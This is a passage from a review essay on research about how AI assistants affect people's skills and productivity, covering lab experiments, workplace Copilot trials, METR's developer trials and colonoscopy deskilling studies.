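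The ways people used the assistant support the same conclusion. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted the participants into six patterns of use. Four people handed all the coding to the assistant. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They had the highest average score, 86%. With groups this small, one unusual participant can change an average substantially.

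Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so differences in their results may reflect differences between the people. In the second fractions trial, those who said they mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't necessarily causal. The 12% who reported not using the assistant at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked without help. The assistant can hardly have caused that gap. More likely, the people who didn't use it were better at fractions or more determined, and three easy pretest problems were too few to show this.

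Randomized encouragement is one way to avoid self-selection. The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* used a version of it by varying the penalty for asking for help. Of its 124 participants, 42 had no assistant, 43 lost 0.1 points for each hint and 39 lost 0.18 points. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object. Participants with the lower penalty asked for 6.7 hints on average, compared with 3.3 for those with the higher penalty.

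All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly between the first unaided test and the last. The gain was 1.95 objects per minute without the assistant, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap ones. We would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the difference between cheap hints and no assistant reached only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, a lenient standard. Final accuracy did not differ, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without the assistant. The comparison tests the effect of the price and availability of help rather than the effect of using it, because the researchers did not randomize who asked for help.

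In other experiments, access to an ordinary chatbot has improved unaided performance. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, with or without AI. Access to AI raised scores on an unaided knowledge test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gain was still there a week later. Fan, who gives the sample as 211, reports that the gains went mainly to students who used the assistant to explain concepts, and that those who used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a laboratory experiment by Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam. Access to a GPT-4 tutor raised their scores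 by 0.23 standard deviations.

The instructions may account for part of the contrast. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, which encourages delegating to the assistant, while Contractor and Reyes asked students to learn about a topic. Neither experiment varied the instructions, so this is a guess. Chance may also explain some of the contrast. Fan cites a systematic review in which only 21% of 56 studies were large enough to meet minimum requirements for statistical power.

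The trials show that a short period of assistance can change what people do alone immediately afterwards, for better or worse. There is less evidence for the favored explanation, that the outcome depends on who does the thinking. Fan counts three studies that randomized the kind of help people received and none that randomized how much of the reasoning they did themselves. A researcher could test the explanation more directly by requiring some participants to attempt each problem before seeing an answer, and checking that they did.

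### Using AI again

Assistance can also change what people choose to do next, even when it doesn't change their skills. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,691 participants, using small tasks such as adding 27 and 56. In the third experiment, they randomly assigned 592 people to complete two tasks with a chatbot, complete two tasks alone, or fill in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot.

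People who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Unlike the logic-puzzle study, this experiment randomized use itself, because people in the chatbot group had to use it before they could go on, so the increase is an effect of having used AI. People who had started alone did not later use the chatbot less than the questionnaire group, which suggests that the gap arose because starting with the chatbot increased later use.

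The extra use had little practical benefit. In the second experiment, easy tasks took 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without, partly because people had to write or paste a prompt. Yet those who had just used it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues see a risk that use creates mistaken confidence, which then leads to more use. They also acknowledge that inertia could explain the result, since they measured people's choices immediately. Someone who already has a chatbot open may keep using it but still start work without it the next morning.

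### From minutes to months

Adults don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the loss in Liu and colleagues' trials must have other causes. One is missed practice, since many in the AI group had copied answers, while the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution to any they got wrong.

Another possible explanation is disruption, since people who had been getting answers in seconds suddenly had to work unaided, with no warning and no money at stake. Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers shift people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. In the second fractions trial, the control group also lost a sidebar, which rules out the changed screen as the explanation. But that sidebar held only solutions they had already seen, so they lost nothing useful. A higher rate of skipping right after losing the assistant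 could come from irritation as easily as from a lasting loss of persistence.

Disruption from losing the assistant explains less in the other experiments. The Turkish students took four exams, so after the first session they knew they would lose the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested concepts that people had either learned or not, so extra effort would have had a limited effect.

Whether a performance gap comes from missed practice or from irritation at losing the assistant matters for long-term use, because the effect of missed practice lasts until someone makes up for it, while irritation may be gone by the next day. An experiment could separate the two by warning half the participants that the assistant will disappear, paying for correct answers, and testing everyone again a day later. If the gap closed under those conditions, it would have been mostly due to expectations and motivation.

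How much of a loss survives between sessions also determines what happens over months. Suppose that each day of use costs e points of unaided performance, and that a share r of the previous day's loss remains. The total loss after n days is then

Lₙ = r × Lₙ₋₁ + e

and if r is below 1, it levels off at e / (1 − r). Take a daily cost of 1 point. If nothing carries over to the next day, the loss stays at 1 point however long the person uses the assistant. If half carries over, it levels off at 2 points, and if 90% does, at 10 points. If everything carried over, the loss would reach 120 points after 120 working days, which is impossible on a 100-point test, so the daily cost would have to shrink along the way. On the first day all four cases look identical. Liu and colleagues tested people only on that first day, and they say that they don't know whether the impairment lasts for hours or days,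 or whether it builds up with use.

The daily loss may not stay constant either. It would grow if people delegated more over time, as Yu and colleagues fear, and attitudes to a chatbot can shift within days, as they did in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues. It would shrink if people learned to ask for explanations, or did enough of the work themselves to stay in practice. It could even become a gain. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, contrasts the Turkish students with customer-service agents who kept some of their improvement when their assistant was down.

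Delayed tests suggest that both gains and losses in knowledge can last a week or more. The gain in Contractor and Reyes's experiment persisted for a week. In a trial by André Barcaui with 120 participants, which Fan describes, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a control group on a surprise test 45 days later. However, these tests measure how long the effects of a single episode of learning last, while a worker who uses an assistant daily has a new episode each day.

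The closest thing to a randomized test over months is a chess study by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in which 216 chess club members trained at home for 12 weeks. About half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026). Everyone received the same automatic tips from the training app, according to the project's *Research platform overview*, and one group could also request help that revealed the solution. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the group that could request help improved by 30% and the other group by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the players knew they were relying on the help too much but used it more and more as the weeks went on.

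Three months gave these players time to adapt, and knowing about the problem was not enough to make them cut back. Their result makes it harder to dismiss the effects in the one-hour experiments as a passing disruption. But both groups received AI tips and both improved, so the comparison isolates the effect of help on request and does not show how either group would have done without AI. The gap at the end of 12 weeks could also reflect a loss that kept growing or one that levelled off after the second week. Regular tests without AI during the 12 weeks could show which happened.

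The evidence over longer periods is observational. PPC Land describes a working paper by David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. The paper links generative AI to an 18% rise in homework scores and a 20% fall in closed-book exam scores. Bastani and colleagues saw the same pattern of higher scores on assisted work and lower scores on unaided work within a single class session. However, the students in the working paper chose whether to use AI, and some may have started using it because they were already falling behind.

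## Randomized trials in real workplaces

An employer can prevent self-selection by assigning access to an AI assistant at random, and several employers have run such trials for months. The largest took place while licenses were scarce. A later trial, among programmers, had problems because many people were no longer willing to work without AI.

### Six months of Copilot at 66 firms

Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a generative AI assistant to Outlook, Teams, Word and other office programs. A firm could buy at most 300 licenses at the time. Participating firms agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random and to recruit at least two workers for each of those licenses. 3,684 workers received a license and 3,453 were in the control group. The firms chose the employees, who were mostly early or mid-career analysts, project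 managers and similar staff. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft, though Dillon and colleagues state that they had full discretion over the results and that the company reviewed the paper only for privacy.

Copilot licenses were too scarce for most employees to have one, so the control group was easy to justify. The comparison was imperfect because some people in the control group obtained licenses and anyone could use ChatGPT. The trial therefore estimates what an integrated assistant adds to whatever people were already using.

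Dillon and colleagues used telemetry, the automatic records of what people do in software. The records began at least four months before anyone received a license and continued for up to 24 weeks afterwards, so they could compare each license holder's change over time with that of control workers at the same firm.

License holders used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average. About 10% never opened it, and 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% when the licenses arrived and settled at around 37% in the last two months. The firm was the strongest predictor of use, accounting for 26% of the variation, compared with 12% for people's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and less than 5% for industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management practices explain much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

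Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. Over 24 weeks, that is one or two weeks of use at the first firm and 18 at the second. Six months of access can therefore mean almost no use or use in most weeks, and a study that reports only the length of access will average the two.

### Email, evenings and meetings

In the latest version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report that in the second half of the trial, the 80% of license holders who used Copilot spent two hours less on email each week, a fall of 17%. They also worked an estimated 22 minutes less each week outside their regular hours. In the May 2025 version, this measure counted only email outside the eight hours of the day when a person had been most active before the trial. People could have spent less time on email in the evening but more on work in other programs, so the result may be compatible with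 observational findings that AI intensifies work.

The saving in email time appeared in the first month and persisted, even though weekly use declined. This looks more like the immediate effect of a useful tool than a habit that strengthens over months.

Some of the saving may also come from how telemetry defines time spent on email. A session in Outlook continues until a person has gone 15 minutes without reading a message. If someone checks email every ten minutes while writing a report, the telemetry counts the whole time as email. If Copilot led people to read their messages in fewer, longer sittings, recorded email time would fall even if they spent just as long reading. Dillon and colleagues found fewer sessions, and regular users gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least half an hour. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a report on the experiment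 when it had 56 firms, used a narrower measure of time spent reading email. By that measure, workers averaged three hours a week rather than almost twelve, and the offer of Copilot saved 12 minutes.

Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot more in Teams, the meeting software, than in any other program. License holders didn't complete more documents either. Dillon and colleagues argue that people can reorganize their own inbox whenever they like, but need colleagues to agree to shorter or fewer meetings. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. If the explanation is right, meetings should have changed more for workers with more such colleagues, but there was no clear difference between workers with many and workers with few. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because even in the half with more such colleagues, only 37% of close colleagues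 had access on average. A firm where everyone has an assistant may change in ways this trial could not detect.

### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

The estimated time saving for Copilot users changed considerably between versions of the paper, but the estimated effect of being offered Copilot stayed almost the same. Our figure for the effect of the offer in the latest version comes from Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*.

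| Version | Email time saved per week, everyone offered Copilot | Email time saved per week, users | Definition of a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) | Someone who used the tool |
| May 2025 | 1.3 hours | 3.6 hours (31%) | Someone who used it in more than half of the weeks |
| Latest | 1.4 hours | 2 hours (17%) | One of the 80% of license holders who used it |

The figures for users depend on who counts as a user, because each is the offer's effect divided by how much the offer raised the share of users. In the May version, 1.3 divided by 3.6 implies that the offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users. In the latest version, 1.4 divided by 2 implies that the offer raised the share of users by about 70 percentage points. Roughly the same total saving is therefore spread over about twice as many people, so the saving per user is about half as large.

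The lower figure is a more credible average for users because it includes occasional ones. The effect of the offer is more useful to an employer considering buying licenses for a similar workforce, since some licenses will go unused.

### What the Copilot trial did not measure

Microsoft did not give the researchers the content of anyone's messages or documents, so they could not judge whether replies were correct or whether a summary had left out something important. One result does suggest that people changed how they check information. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week, from an average of 158, yet replied to about as many conversations as before. Dillon and colleagues find this unsurprising if Copilot was summarizing email threads. Reading summaries instead of the originals would reflect poor judgment only if people relied on summaries that were often wrong, which the researchers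 could not determine from the number of emails opened.

Nobody tested what the workers could do without Copilot either, although a single test at the end of the trial could have provided the long-term evidence on skill that the field lacks. The trial was well suited to such a test because, after six months, its two randomly assigned groups had different amounts of exposure to Copilot. Suppose regular use had lowered people's scores on a 20-question unaided test from 80% to 74%. Since the offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users, the groups' average scores would have differed by about 2 percentage points. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.1, about 800 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference, and the trial had more than 3,400 in each.

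### Other trials of three months or more

Trials with software developers have measured output more directly. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues analyze three field experiments with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed company. The Microsoft experiment included 1,521 developers and lasted seven months, while the Accenture experiment lasted four. At the third company, everyone got access within two months, though some teams got it six weeks before others. According to DX's *Copilot’s impact on productivity*, developers with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. At Microsoft, the only statistically significant increase was in pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code.

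Cui and colleagues also compared the first three months with later ones. The gain grew over time in one statistical model, but the estimates based on random assignment were too imprecise to confirm this. Even a confirmed increase could have several explanations, such as developers learning to use the assistant better or starting to submit smaller changes.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade distributed 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licenses from October to December 2024. Volunteers received about 70% of them, and the department assigned the rest at random to get a representative mix of roles and grades. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that employees were largely satisfied but that the department found no evidence of higher productivity. Assigning some licenses at random made the participants more typical of the workforce but did not create a control group, and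 most participants were still volunteers. The finding is therefore weak evidence about productivity, though it does show that employers can't infer a productivity gain from user satisfaction.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Programmers in a METR trial were satisfied with AI while it was slowing them down. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The programmer Simon Willison notes that participants' experience with AI tools varied.

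The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each task. In its account of a later trial, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save time, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a report on a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) puts their average overestimate at 40 percentage points.

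The size of the slowdown is uncertain, but there is little doubt that participants misjudged the tools' effect. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, tasks took 2% longer, far from the 20% time saving participants estimated. The slowdown applies to people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well.

A developer who completes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken by hand, so experience does little to correct a false impression of how much time AI saved. A person who can't tell whether a tool saved time this morning is also unlikely to notice that they now work a little more slowly without it than they did six months ago.

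Self-reports nevertheless keep getting more favorable. In the 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. These estimates are of value, which can rise without saving time if people take on more useful tasks. METR doubts that the effects are so large. Its staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

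### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had adopted coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It again randomized individual tasks and collected data on more than 800 of them from 57 developers, including ten from the first trial.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

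METR has little confidence in these figures because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to participate. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

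Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would shorten 60 of them by 5% and the other 40 by 50%. The average time saving is 23%. If she withholds from the trial 30 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the average for the remaining 70 falls to about 11%, even though the tool hasn't changed.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that AI really does help more on the withheld tasks, but developers chose those tasks by the savings they expected, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be far too optimistic. A lower bound is still plausible, because developers could overestimate the benefit on every task and still know which tasks benefit most.

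METR judged other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest manual tasks, the ones they complete make manual work look faster than it is. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, such as more documentation or more tests, so the times with and without AI weren't always for equivalent work. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

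Returning developers went from a slowdown with AI in the first trial to an apparent time saving in the second, which has several possible causes. The tools had improved, and the developers had had more practice with them. The developers may also have become slower without AI, which would look like a larger benefit in a trial that randomizes tasks. METR designed the trials to measure productivity, and the two estimates can't separate these explanations.

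### Habit, better tools or lower pay

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, takes the refusals to mean that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't work without it. One participant's comment to METR supports this reading. The developer said that doing too much work the old way was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

But people also refuse to give up a tool because it works well. METR attributes most of the refusals to developers' higher expectations of what AI can do, and thinks that its cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour contributed too. For the developer who faced 20 hours of manual work instead of two hours with AI, the 18 extra hours would have brought in $900 at the new rate and $2,700 at the old one. An experienced programmer can turn down 18 hours of tedious work for $900 without being dependent on AI.

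The refusals are good evidence that practices have changed. Many developers now treat AI as the normal way to work, at least for some tasks. The refusals are poor evidence of lost skill, since developers who always use AI may still be able to work without it. They also don't establish a habit in the stricter sense of a preference that goes beyond the tool's benefits.

Researchers could look for such a habit by asking developers how much they would have to be paid to do a particular task by hand, then comparing the answers with the time AI actually saves on similar tasks. If developers demanded high pay even where AI saved no time, its usefulness could not explain their reluctance. They might still believe it saved time, so the researchers would also have to tell them the measured savings and ask again. Randomly varying the pay would show how much of the refusal in the second trial came from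 the lower rate.

Refusals to work without AI make long-term effects harder to study. METR believes it is missing data on the most active AI adopters, who are also the people most likely to have been changed by months of use. A trial that recruits only people still willing to work without AI could find little change in skill even if heavy users had lost a great deal.

### Proposed redesigns

METR has proposed six ways to continue its research, and most of them would help researchers measure productivity but not detect gradual change. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more developers to work without AI, but would leave little time for skills to change. Researchers could avoid asking anyone to give up AI by using observational data, including transcripts of work with AI, or better questionnaires combined with records of how people spend their time. With either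 method, they would again be comparing people who chose how much to use AI. Evaluations of AI agents working alone measure the agents' abilities, not those of the people who use them.

Another proposal is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. If such a trial lasted for months and ended with an unaided test for everyone, it could detect a loss of skill. But METR expects this design to worsen selection bias among developers and to have less statistical power. The control group would also have to give up AI altogether, which people who won't do half of their work without it are unlikely to do.

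The remaining proposal is for researchers to give everyone a fixed task, which would at least stop developers from withholding the tasks they dread. Researchers could also adapt it to measure skill by paying developers well to work without AI for an afternoon every few months. More heavy users might agree to this because it is much less demanding than giving up AI for half of a job. Repeated tests would show whether their unaided performance was falling, though researchers would still need a control group to show that AI was the cause.

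## Professionals' unaided performance before and after AI

To detect a loss of skill, researchers need measurements of unaided work from before the assistant was introduced and from months afterwards. Some workplaces routinely collect such measurements. Hospitals record what doctors find and call centres record how quickly staff solve problems, including at times when the assistant is off.

### Colonoscopy at four Polish centres

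In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals treat the rate as a measure of quality.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used this rate to look for a loss of skill. In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The centres were in a randomized trial, so the system was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after installation,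 when doctors were still getting used to the system. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before installation, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%.

The patients in the two periods differed, so the researchers ran a regression that adjusted for sex, for being 60 or older, and for alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The odds are the number of procedures in which an adenoma was detected divided by the number in which none was, so before AI they were 226/569, or 0.397. Multiplying by 0.69 gives 0.274, which corresponds to a detection rate of 21.5%. The unadjusted odds ratio was 0.70, so these patient characteristics explain almost none of the fall.

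The uncertainty follows from the counts. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[0.284 × 0.716/795 + 0.224 × 0.776/648] ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from −10.5 to −1.6 points, as the paper reports.

This calculation treats the change as the same for every doctor. The regression let doctors start from different levels, but it too estimated a single change for all of them. If the true change varies between doctors with a standard deviation of τ points, and the 19 doctors do equal numbers of procedures, then

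standard error = √(2.3² + τ²/19)

With τ = 10, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval, −12.4 to +0.3, includes zero. Unequal caseloads would widen the interval further. The smaller standard error is appropriate for judging whether these 19 doctors found fewer adenomas, but estimating what would happen to other doctors requires the larger one.

The study was too small to measure τ, because four of the doctors did fewer than ten procedures in one of the periods. But there are signs that the change varied. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors. The change also differed between centres, as the counts show.

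| Centre | Before AI | After AI, procedures without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, with an interval from −9.5 to +0.6. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the centres with high initial rates could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why Centre 3 fell more than Centre 2. It is a weaker explanation for the average fall, because the centres were not selected for having high initial rates.

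### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 14.8% of younger ones. The regression used only those two age groups, so it could not adjust for a shift from 75-year-olds to 65-year-olds. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which should have pushed detection up. More than a third of the patients had no recorded reason for the procedure. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern and thinks the adjustment probably did not remove them all.

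The mix of patients may have shifted because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the free capacity to take more people off their waiting lists for diagnostic procedures. If these people were at lower risk than those whom doctors had seen promptly, detection would have fallen even if no one's skill had changed.

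Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and that busier or more tired doctors might find less. But these figures cover only diagnostic procedures, and doctors who did more of them because screening was suspended may not have been much busier overall. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 procedures to the earlier figure, which looks more like a quota of about 200 each than a count of everything they did. The paper mentions no quota, but if there was one, the increase would be weak evidence of a heavier workload.

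In the second period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 186 of 734 procedures, or 25.3%. An earlier randomized trial had found that the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so with unchanged doctors and patients it should have lifted the rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Detection was therefore probably lower than expected on days both with and without AI. Lower-risk patients, a fuller schedule, or doctors becoming worse at searching in general would have that effect. This pattern fits less well with the idea that the missing markers only disrupted doctors on days when the system was off.

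Zhou also notes that it is unclear from the paper whether every patient in the later group without AI was randomly assigned to it. If schedulers or doctors knew which days were AI days, they could have moved some patients. Even perfect randomization would have protected only the comparison between AI days and other days in the same period, not the comparison with the previous autumn. The study also had no centre without AI to show what would have happened anyway. Budzyń and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that three months is too short for such experienced doctors' skills to drift on their own. This is reasonable about skill, but patients and schedules can change in a week, and both changed in this study.

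Osmani also doubted the deskilling explanation because he thought people with 27 years of experience were unlikely to lose a skill in three months. He suggested they might have changed their habits instead. A doctor who withdraws the camera a little faster, or looks around the screen less, would find fewer adenomas but could immediately return to the old habit. The study has no data on withdrawal time, which might have shown whether doctors were withdrawing the camera faster. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was marking polyps. This supports the idea that AI changes how doctors look at the screen, at least while the markers are there.

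In a letter that shares the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation" as a better description. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus on something else, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a lesion. They consider this safe as long as institutions maintain the skills people need when the tool fails, for instance by scheduling periods of work without AI. The study's results give this idea little direct support. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.063 against 0.062), but there is no sign that they improved at anything.

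In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. That caution is reasonable. The fall among these 19 doctors is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI was only one of several things that changed that winter.

Their original paper also raised the possibility that a loss of unaided skill had inflated AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials. In the Polish data, AI appears to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the rate was 28.4% before anyone had AI. A trial that randomizes whole hospitals avoids this problem, because doctors at the comparison hospitals have no AI to depend on. One such trial covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma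 detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose by 4 percentage points at facilities with AI and fell slightly at those without. Dependence on AI in the comparison group therefore can't fully explain the gains in earlier trials. However, this result is for assisted performance and doesn't show how well the doctors who had AI would now do without it.

### Colonoscopy in Japan and Norway

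Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single centre in Japan for three years. The centre had AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Matching similar patients left 4,712 procedures, half of them with AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors.

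Okumura and colleagues tracked doctors' performance with cumulative sums, running totals that rise when a doctor does better than a reference rate. In a simple version with a reference rate of 25%, each procedure in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75, and every other procedure subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 procedures gains 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5 points. In rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

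The total can keep rising even when a doctor's performance falls. In the simple version, a doctor who slips from 35% to 28% is still above the reference rate, so the line still rises, only less steeply. A bigger problem is that all the doctors worked both with and without AI, so no comparison group shows how much they would have improved over three years without it. The study makes a large, lasting loss at this centre unlikely but can't exclude a smaller one masked by ordinary learning.

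The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring, but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners. It also says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors.

In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) also point out that doctors in the Japanese data who worked without AI found more of the dangerous lesions, including invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's response, *Reply to Henry and East*, reports 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The two groups were the same size, so the rates of high-grade adenomas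 per patient were nearly equal. The disputed percentages for these adenomas (4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it) seem to be shares of all lesions found rather than of patients, and the figure for AI is lower partly because AI finds so many small lesions. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The Japanese team attributes it to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across and a doctor would be unlikely to need AI to notice one that large.

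The exchange also shows a weakness in the adenoma detection rate, the measure all these studies depend on. A doctor can raise the rate by finding more tiny growths, and may lower it by ignoring them, without much effect on cancer.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a withdrawal test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, performing 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure doesn't depend on laboratory results, and it excludes the smallest polyps.

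| Share of procedures with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell by 1.1 points from the first phase (304 of 1,075) to the last (284 of 1,045). The 95% interval for the change is about −4.9 to +2.7, which does not account for differences between doctors. Pedersen and colleagues report no deskilling. The data are evidence against a loss as large as 6 points, but a loss of 3 or 4 points remains possible.

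The inexperienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain mostly because of who did the procedures. Three of the seven had low detection rates from the start and did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. Comparing each doctor with themselves gives an odds ratio of 1.03 between the first and last phases, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. By the last phase, these doctors were about a year and a half further into the study, so some improvement would be expected from experience alone. The lack of improvement could mean that time with AI taught them little, or that there were too few procedures to tell.

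The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one, because the two are not far apart statistically and the studies tested different situations. The changes among experienced doctors were −6.0 points in Poland and −1.1 in Norway, a difference of about 5 points with a standard error of about 3. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline might occur during exposure and disappear once the tool is gone, which would make it more a matter of habit than of lost skill. A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid little attention to the AI, and so had little reason to become dependent on it. It did not help them find more polyps, and the researchers mention that some doctors found its alerts irritating.

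None of these studies has a control group of doctors who never used AI. A registered randomized trial of trainees, summarized on the website Syfrah, should help. Trainees with no previous structured exposure will learn either with or without AI. At the end of the first year, the trial will compare the share of adenomas each group misses and then swap the groups.

### Outages at a customer-service firm

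A hospital has to decide to turn its AI off, but at other workplaces the software fails on its own. Researchers can use these outages as a natural experiment, an event outside anyone's control that divides people or periods much as a random draw would. The timing of an outage doesn't depend on how well staff are working that day, and staff can't prepare for it.

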